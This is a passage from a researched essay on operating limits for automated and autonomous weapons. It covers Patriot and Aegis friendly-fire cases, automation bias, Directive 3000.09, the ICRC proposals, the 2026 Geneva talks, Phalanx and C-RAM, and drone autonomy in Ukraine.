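After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put the launchers on standby.

On 2 April, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a possible launch, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

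Patriot would fire on its own only if a track was classified as a ballistic missile, the battery was in automatic mode, and a launcher was at ready. With the false track on the screen, the first two conditions were met and only standby prevented a launch, so an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

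The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted position, but a US Navy F/A-18 was flying nearby, and the seeker locked on to it. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Keeping Patriot launchers on standby blocks a launch even when the radar and the software are wrong, as the key does on an Aegis ship. But the people who control the key and the doctrine on the ship work in the same room. In the Patriot battalion, the person who released the launchers was at headquarters, while the batteries' crews had the mode setting in front of them.

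An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not destroyed the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, then barred them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. The new rule made another fratricide much less likely, but it left Patriot nearly useless against its main targets, ballistic missiles, which often arrive before a crew can get authorization. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

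### Two fratricides in how many chances?

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the board's summary said that Patriot appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles and called the system a "substantial success". Adding the two jets makes 11 engagements, which matches Hawley's total. The jets were 18% of these engagements, but the sample is so small that the underlying share could be anywhere from about 2% to 52% at 95% confidence.

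Patriot's defenders can reply that 11 is the wrong denominator for its error rate. The coalition fielded about 60 Patriot batteries. If each of the 41,000 sorties had passed each battery once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and two errors would be a rate of less than one in a million. Most sorties came near only some of the batteries, but an aircraft could pass the same battery more than once, so the board's description of "millions" of encounters is plausible.

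Even a very low error rate can produce accidents in that many encounters. If Patriot makes a fatal error in one encounter in a million, the chance of at least one such error in a million independent encounters is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

With 2.5 million encounters, the chance of at least one error rises to 92%, and the chance of two or more is 71%, so the two fratricides are about what this error rate would produce. The encounters were not really independent, though, because the same broad criteria and the same missing equipment affected many of them.

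The dispute is mostly about which risk to measure. The 18% figure is the chance that something Patriot fired at was friendly, which matters to an officer deciding whether to approve a shot. It depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired ten times as many and Patriot had shot down 90, it would have been about 2%, without any improvement in the weapon. A pilot would care more about the risk per sortie, which was about 1 in 20,000. Neither figure counts near misses, such as when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 in March 2003.

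Although the risk per sortie was low, the board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The board also criticized poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the Airbus A300 for an F-14 fighter, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired at it. All 290 people on board died.

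The Navy's investigators replayed the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had measured the airliner correctly. The airliner was climbing steadily inside a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian IFF code, but sailors reported that it was descending and speeding up toward the ship. One operator also reported a military IFF code, probably because his equipment was still set to interrogate aircraft near the airport and picked up a reply from one of them. The ship sent most of its radio warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

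The investigators thought that stress had led crew members who expected an attack to unconsciously distort the data. A later explanation is that the display was partly to blame. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and reassigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong altitude. The large screens also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings under fire.

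The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted its computer too much, so training people to be skeptical of automation would help a crew like that one. The same training might harm a crew like that of Vincennes, which would have done better to believe its computer. Both crews needed another source of information to check against, such as a list of scheduled flights or a working link to headquarters.

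### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The jets were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman after the first American strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen during the carrier's deployment. The Houthis had responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to help defend the ships.

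The aircraft and the ship both had equipment to prevent the shootdown. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which summarizes the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks and that the sailors on watch did not know it was down. A new watch had just taken over, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Link 16 data network, which lets ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble.

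The crew believed all the friendly jets had landed. When the two F/A-18s appeared as unknown tracks, sailors took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain ordered the shots. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes investigators as saying the crew acted on "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Suppose that ten friendly jets approach for every enemy missile, and that a working IFF fails to identify 1% of the jets. There will then be one unidentified jet for every ten missiles, so an unidentified track is a missile about 91% of the time. If the ship's IFF is broken, all the jets are unidentified, and the figure drops to about 9%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a sailor who does not know about the fault will be roughly ten times too confident that an unidentified track is a missile.

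The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at the second jet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind after its motor had burned out. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

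The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain, Justin Hodges, whom the Navy relieved of command in January 2025. They also blamed poor coordination. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the rest of the strike group. But a Navy officer told reporters that the same IFF fault existed across the fleet, so any other Aegis crew that trusted its IFF could have made the same mistake. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

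### Friendly fire in the 2026 Gulf war

Coalition forces have had further friendly-fire losses in the war with Iran, but the evidence so far doesn't implicate an automatic mode. On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says they were "mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery on the ground. But Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, attributes all three losses to one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot, who fired three missiles.

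CENTCOM would not comment further on the newspaper's account. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets only as losses to friendly fire. If the pilot was responsible, the case shows that humans, as well as machines, can repeat a mistake quickly.

*Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter probably shot down a US F-16 off Oman on 4 December, citing people who knew of the initial review. CENTCOM was still investigating.

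Patriot was involved in a different kind of accident on 9 March, when an explosion over Bahrain injured 32 people and wrecked homes. The United States and Bahrain blamed an Iranian drone. Almost two weeks later, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot missile was involved but said it had intercepted a drone (Military Times, *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*, 2026). In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (2026), Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the missile was US-operated. They think its explosion at low altitude did most of the damage, since they found no drone debris. Their evidence includes a video in which the missile takes a low path, while the smoke trail of an earlier one rises steeply.

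Interceptors have to fly low to hit low-flying drones, so a battery defending a town may have to fire them low over houses. Patriot's target criteria don't cover what lies under the missile's path, so only a limit on the direction of fire or a commander's judgment could protect the people below.

### Five ways for a limit to fail

| What went wrong | Example | The limit concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong object fits the criteria | Tornado, 2003 | Speed, altitude and descent that mark an anti-radiation missile |
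| A setting is wrong or forgotten | Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Launchers on standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode |
| Nobody enforces the limit | Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | How long the computer may run before a restart |
| The surroundings change | Gettysburg, 2024 | Firing only at tracks that IFF and Link 16 do not show as friendly |
| An enemy works around the limit | Abqaiq, 2019 | The area that the radars watch |

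Most accidents involve more than one of these failures, and the Tornado and Gettysburg cases involve several. Separating them is still useful because each failure needs a different remedy. Narrower criteria would have helped the Tornado but not the F/A-18, which was hit by a missile pursuing a target that didn't exist.

The failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, let an enemy missile through. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO later found that the Patriot battery protecting the area had been running for about 100 hours without a restart. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it stored a tenth as a binary fraction cut off after 24 digits, which made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds wrong. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was

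3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

A Scud flies about 1,700 meters a second, so it would have moved almost 600 meters in that time, and Patriot searched for it in the wrong part of the sky. The designers had expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. The Army had warned users about very long running times but never told them how long was too long, so crews had no limit to follow.

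The Vincennes shootdown also belongs in this group. The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code, which should have prevented the shot. But the crew had to apply these limits themselves, and the computer did not block the launch.

Changed surroundings can mislead designers as well as crews. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defense system from the 1970s. Safeguard was built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, returning jets and interference from other radars, where the same logic made mistakes that Safeguard would have had little chance to make.

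An enemy can deliberately fool a weapon, which happened in none of the friendly-fire cases above, or avoid it. The more precisely the enemy knows the weapon's limits, the easier it is to avoid. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi Arabia's oil plant at Abqaiq even though the country had Patriot batteries. A Patriot radar watches only one sector at a time. The Saudis mainly expected attacks from Yemen, to the south, but US officials concluded that the weapons had come from the north. The drones and missiles also flew low, which shortens the distance at which a radar can detect them.

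### Why crews accept the computer's label

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did, or to overlook what the system does not report. Gettysburg's crew made a related mistake when it treated the lack of a "friend" reply as evidence of an enemy. Hawley calls automation bias "automation misuse" and identifies it as a major cause of Patriot's two fratricides.

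He argues that operators of a manual weapon practice every step each time they use it, while operators of an automated one mostly watch, so they lose skill and have only a vague understanding of what is happening when something goes wrong. They also see very few errors. About 60 batteries fired two wrongful shots in the 2003 war, so roughly 58 or more batteries fired none, and their crews had good reason to conclude that the classifications were reliable. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

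According to Hawley, the Army made this worse before 2003 by telling crews to trust the system and drilling them in fixed procedures instead of judgment. It had also reduced training and crew experience after the 1991 war. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if someone is sitting at the console. The reviewer in the earlier example rejected 90% of the sensor's wrong targets. A crew that approves whatever the computer recommends rejects none of them, and its review only adds delay.

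Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in the explanation. But he reports that a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. He adds that similar incidents still occurred in later tests of new Patriot software, particularly when testers departed from the script.

After 2003, the Army added such cases to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became experts. Simulators can show a crew more false tracks in a day than it would encounter in a career, but Hawley doubts that more practice is enough, because the dangerous cases are the ones that trainers fail to imagine. He also thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise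 a complex automated weapon reliably.

Hawley considers automatic modes necessary against large salvos of ballistic missiles, but he wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they need to check it.

### Stopping after the first mistake

Scharre argues that the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon, which waits for approval before each shot, is a natural fail-safe even if they miss the first error. If the weapon starts choosing wrong targets, the operator can stop approving them. A fully autonomous weapon could keep firing, and if many copies failed together, the result could be what he calls "mass fratricide".

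The 2003 war partly supports him. Any aircraft flying toward a Patriot battery with a broken IFF set risked being classified as a missile. Commanders put the launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down, and the Air Force took control of firing after the F/A-18 was shot down. Those corrections were slow and one backfired, but Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft in the war.

The Gettysburg incident shows how quickly a person has to intervene. The cruiser fired its two missiles about a minute apart, and at that pace it could have fired about five at its own side during the five minutes without a cease-fire order. Having the captain approve each shot did not help, because both approvals rested on the same false belief. For a human fail-safe to work, the person needs some sign that the last shot was wrong. The clearest sign that night came by radio from the people under fire.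 The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado might not have heard such a call, because it had no link to its headquarters.

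## US policy and proposed treaty rules on operating limits

After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its authorization. The order covered one war, and the command that issued it could have withdrawn it at any time. A limit lasts longer if someone above the commander imposes it. For American forces, the main rule of this kind is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. A treaty could bind governments as well as their officers, but states have discussed one in Geneva for 13 years without agreeing on its terms.

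### Stay inside the limits, stop, or ask

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

The directive requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intends, but sets no maximum for either. An officer can comply whether they intend a munition to search 20 square km for ten minutes or 2,000 square km for six hours. If the munition cannot stay within those limits and jamming prevents it from requesting operator input, it has to stop. The rule works only if the weapon can detect that it has passed a limit, which a munition with drifting or spoofed navigation may not be able to do.

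The department's directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The definition expressly rejects the lowest-risk policy, which is never to fire.

Mines are outside the directive altogether, as are cyber weapons. That presumably includes torpedo mines like CAPTOR, despite the wide area they cover.

### Testing without a pass mark

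Testers must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" as well as the behavior that designers expect. If engineers change the software after the main operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states, which may each need their own tests. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

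The directive sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon, so "sufficient confidence" could mean 300 trials without a failure or 30,000. Testing has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and one senior official oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The landmine protocol, by contrast, sets maximum failure rates for the timers and their backups.

There is a little evidence on how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials who run ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO compared the projects with a 2021 memo on responsible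 AI, not with Directive 3000.09, and some were at an early stage, so the survey is not evidence that anyone broke the directive. But the office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February, which makes good monitoring less likely.

### Which weapons skip senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Four categories skip this review:

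- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them by intercepting objects in "time-critical or saturation attacks";
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

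These categories depend mainly on how a military uses a weapon, so the same Phalanx gun could fall inside or outside them:

| Use of the gun | Senior review | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| On a destroyer, against missiles, with the crew watching | Not needed | Supervised defense of a crewed ship |
| On an uncrewed vessel, against missiles, with a remote operator watching | Not needed | Supervised defense of an uncrewed vessel |
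| On a destroyer, with nobody able to stop it | Needed | No supervision |
| On a base, against people | Needed | The targets are not objects |
| On a vehicle sent out to hunt enemy drones | Needed | The gun is attacking, not defending |

The exemptions are therefore operating envelopes, with limits on targets, place, occasion and supervision. They bind users as well as designers, because commanders need approval to use a weapon outside them. Even an approved weapon needs a new review if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved.

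But the exemptions don't depend on how cluttered the area is. The Patriot batteries defending bases in 2003 would have qualified for the second category no matter how many friendly jets were flying past. The third category also doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massive, so a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could choose its own targets even when its operator had time to approve each shot. Exempt weapons still have to meet the testing rules and the rule to stop or ask the operator.

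Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how it is used. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. A homing munition that finds its target after launch still qualifies if crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the selected targets. By this definition, a Sensor Fuzed Weapon dropped on a column the aircrew can see is semi-autonomous, while a Harpy sent to search for any radar of a listed type is autonomous. The old Tomahawk anti-ship missile is hard to classify because merchant ships could enter its search area during flight.

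Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Relaxing a procedure could therefore turn one into an autonomous weapon without a hardware change. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

### The update that President Trump ordered

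On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a review every year. The stated aims are to keep up with rapidly evolving AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Neither aim implies tighter or looser limits. The memorandum also sets terms for companies that sell AI to national security agencies.

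Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite of the department's rules on autonomous weapons. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. He wrote that the existing rules keep weapons "geographically delimited in use" and allow people to terminate them.

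The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon was still revising the directive late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which summarizes reporting by The Washington Post. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 limits appear to remain in force. However, the Pentagon could have changed them without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

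*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the new doctrine anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also suggests that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems" and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special do both, though the department may not call them AI.

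Hegseth is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. The memo sets deadlines for guidance to the services, new authorities from Congress and the choice of a commander. None of the deadlines Vincent lists concerns operating limits.

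### The ICRC's proposed rules

A US directive binds only US forces, and the department that issued it can revise it. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets (for example, only objects that are military by nature), on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used. It also wants effective human supervision, with time to intervene.

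Applied strictly, the first ban could cover any weapon that nobody can fully test. But it applies to how a military uses a weapon as well as to its design, so a munition might be predictable enough to use over an empty sea but not over a town. Narrow operating limits could therefore make an imperfectly tested weapon lawful.

| Issue | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | Whatever the commander intends | Treaty limits, without figures so far |
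| People as targets | Possible after senior review | Ban |
| Unpredictable weapons | Tests that give "sufficient confidence" | Ban |
| Civilians nearby | Design and use must account for the risk | Use only where civilians are absent |
| Supervision | A condition for some exemptions | A general requirement |

Diplomats call this combination of bans and restrictions the two-tier approach. The Geneva draft followed the same structure, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes as a "valuable framework".

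### The Geneva text of September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose protocol set the timers for landmines. According to the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026), a group of government experts had to draft the content of possible rules by consensus, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The group had already agreed in 2023 that obeying the law of war may require limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation.

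The experts adopted their final text early on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability and reliability.

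Of these cuts, removing the references to design matters most for operating limits, because the landmine protocol's timers and backups are design requirements. If the rules don't mention design, a state could build a munition with no self-destruct mechanism or maximum search time and would break the rules only by misusing it. Dropping predictability also weakens the basis for the ICRC's first ban.

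The same states also removed a requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays The Washington Post. Campaigners strongly objected. Navies had a legitimate reason to resist a rule without exceptions, because a person would struggle to verify a target in the five seconds a defensive gun has to stop a missile. An exception for missile defense would have met that concern while keeping the check for attacks on vehicles and buildings.

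### Is existing law enough?

Al-Monitor (2026) reported during the March talks that Russia and the United States argue existing law is sufficient. The best reason for their view is that the law already forbids what the limits are meant to prevent. An attacker may not fire indiscriminately, must take feasible precautions, and must cancel a strike that turns out to be unlawful. These duties vary with the circumstances. A thirty-minute search for targets may be reckless above a highway but harmless in mid-ocean, so a single treaty limit on search time would be too loose for one or too strict for the other.

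Their other main reason is competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a US policy that keeps the option of such weapons open in case competitors develop them. The analyst Michael Horowitz, quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, warns that treaty talks may lose touch with "on-the-ground realities". In February, China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

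Supporters of new rules reply that the law places duties on people and states, not on machines, which can leave nobody accountable for a wrongful strike. If a munition hits a bus in the fifth hour of its search, the commander may truthfully say that he could not have foreseen the bus, and the manufacturer may show that the munition worked as specified. If a treaty limited searches to one hour, investigators could ask a much simpler question, which is whether the search exceeded the limit.

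The history of landmines supports adding specific rules to the general law of war. That law already applied to mines, yet armies left vast numbers of them in the ground. Numerical limits on how many timers could fail gave states a standard they could test. A limit on search time is harder to enforce, because an officer can change the setting before each launch and no foreign inspector will see it. New rules would therefore probably help most if they governed design, for example by requiring every loitering munition to have a self-destruct mechanism and a maximum search time that crews cannot extend.

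### The November review conference

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which relies heavily on AI-assisted drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

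The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement". The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity and urged them to act on an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

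By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or 55%, supported moving to negotiations in Geneva, but the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. InfoCom's Greek article *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, and that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere.

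States have set operating limits on a weapon before. In 1996, the convention's parties agreed only to require timers or fences for anti-personnel mines, and governments that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the convention the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban.

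## How the limits widen once a weapon proves useful

Militaries loosen old limits, usually without any change in the law, while diplomats in Geneva argue about new ones. This happens when a weapon works well under narrow conditions, its users come to trust it, and a new threat appears that it could handle under wider conditions. The US military extended its use of the Phalanx gun from missiles to small boats, and then to mortar shells on land. Ukraine and Russia are doing the same with drones, much faster.

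### Phalanx against boats

The original Phalanx does not fire at boats because it engages only objects above a minimum speed. A speedboat at 40 knots moves at about 21 m/s, compared with 300 m/s for a typical anti-ship missile. This limit suited the open ocean, but the Federation of American Scientists page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* explains that naval fighting later moved toward coastal waters, where small craft can attack a ship at close range.

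The Navy could have lowered the minimum speed, but that would have made ferries and fishing boats near a coast eligible targets. Instead, it added an infrared camera with a video tracker in the Block 1B version and left the decision about the new targets to a person. A Navy fact file archived in 2004 described a "man-in-the-loop system" for small boats, helicopters, small aircraft and surface mines, while the gun still engaged missiles automatically.

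Trials in 1977 tested the gun under heavy jamming and against small missile-like targets near islands, but they could not show how well a sailor picks out a hostile boat on a screen. NavWeaps lists a new evaluation of Block 1B aboard the frigate USS Underwood in 1999, a year before the first operational installation, but gives no results.

### Phalanx on land

In June 2004, US commanders in Iraq asked for a way to destroy incoming mortar shells. The Army responded with C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), which links radars and alarms to a land-based Phalanx. *C-RAM* (Bloodsworth, 2010), a presentation by the program's head of testing, dates the first demonstration to November 2004 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The warning function reached Iraq in February 2005, and two guns followed in May.

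At sea, a stray round usually falls in the water. In Iraq, mortar teams preferred to fire from civilian neighborhoods, according to *R2-D2 vs. Mortar Rounds* (2005), so a gun aimed at an incoming shell was often pointing toward people's homes. The Army therefore added limits that the naval gun lacked. It used shells that destroy themselves in flight, and it had an operator certify each target, as Kenney (2012) reports in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*. Operators have more time for this than at sea because a mortar shell may be in the air for 25 seconds. C-RAM also broke off some engagements automatically to protect friendly aircraft, according to Rider (2008) in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*.

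Retesting continued after the guns arrived. Rider counts six major demonstrations and ten smaller tests in three years. Bloodsworth writes that the Army fielded no modification without a safety confirmation from one test organization and a report on capabilities and limitations from another. The program's staff also monitored attacks around the clock and referred critical events to a forensic team, whose findings were used in the next design.

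In its report for fiscal year 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the Pentagon's test office called the rapid testing effective and the deployment a good model for urgent requests. It also noted that crews were using "ad hoc" tactics worked out in demonstrations and in Iraq. The office had submitted no report on C-RAM for the previous year, when the guns were first deployed.

C-RAM made its first intercept in March 2006 and its hundredth two years later, about one a week. Rider does not say how many attempts that took or where the fragments fell. The Army was more cautious with the gun than with the alarm. Bloodsworth lists 15 bases with the alarm but only three with the gun.

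Testing did not always keep up. SeaRAM, a later weapon, replaces the Phalanx gun with a missile launcher. In 2016, DOT&E, the same Pentagon test office, reported that the Navy had failed to develop a practice target that imitates multi-stage supersonic missiles, so the office could not assess SeaRAM against them.

### How jamming moves the decision to the drone

Early in the war in Ukraine, pilots usually steered small attack drones by video until impact. Both sides learned to jam the radio link, which is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to any jammer on the target. Developers responded with software that locks on to an object the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way.

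Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, call this "last mile" autonomy and treat it as a backup, because much of this software takes over only when the connection fails. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones advertises a module that it says can hit even a moving target after the connection is lost. If the pilot chose the target first, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

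How long that remains true depends on the enemy's jammers. A drone whose software recognizes vehicles from 1 km can continue to its target if a jammer cuts the link at 500 m, because the pilot has already locked it on. If a stronger jammer cuts the link at 3 km, the pilot never sees the target clearly. At 100 km/h, the drone needs 108 seconds to get there, in which time a truck at 40 km/h can travel 1.2 km in any direction. The drone has to search about 4.5 square km and select a target without the pilot, much as the Tomahawk anti-ship missile did. The person programming it selects only a type of vehicle and an area, not a particular truck.

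The old requirement that a pilot control the drone to the end becomes harder to justify as jamming spreads. At the midpoints of the success-rate ranges in CSIS's 2025 study, a unit uses nearly seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than one and a half with it. CSIS adds in its 2026 analysis that a typical strike with one drone occupies three to six people.

### What Ukraine and Russia have actually fielded

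There is solid evidence of drones flying autonomously to a chosen target, and CSIS describes navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at several air bases with drones launched from trucks. Its security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to finish the mission along a planned route. Nobody outside the service has confirmed how many did so. The targets were parked aircraft that planners had picked in advance.

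The evidence that drones choose their own targets is much weaker. In 2023, the Ukrainian manufacturer Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out a few strikes without an operator, but no independent observer confirmed this.

The most discussed case is Russia's V2U drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service, which had examined the drone, said it could search for and select targets by itself. Wreckage can show that a drone carries a camera and a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but not whether a person had already chosen the target of a particular strike or how often the software chose the wrong target. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to Russian AI weapons. The CSIS analysis does not settle the question, because its statements about the autonomy of Russian weapons conflict. Most likely, Russia has used the V2U to choose targets in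 some strikes, with results that outsiders do not know.

### When limits narrow again

Limits can also tighten. Commanders took away the Patriot batteries' freedom to fire after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, and the Brimstone missile gained a laser seeker so that an operator could mark its target. In the Patriot case, the military learned of the error within hours because the victims were its own or its allies' pilots.

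If a drone hits the wrong truck 25 km behind enemy lines, the side that launched it may never find out. The users see a successful dive and a fire. They will therefore learn of nearly all the benefits of wider limits but only some of the harm, and they can widen the limits too far without anyone being reckless.

### Why a clean record does not transfer

Suppose a gun has fired 1,000 times at sea, always at a real threat. By the rule of three, its error rate per shot is probably below 0.3%. But that rate is an average over the objects that happened to fly past the gun, so it can be low even if the gun has a flaw that matters only for rare objects.

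Say that the gun's criteria have one flaw, which is that they also accept helicopters. At sea, one in every 1,000 objects that meet the criteria is a friendly helicopter. The chance of firing 1,000 times without hitting one is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

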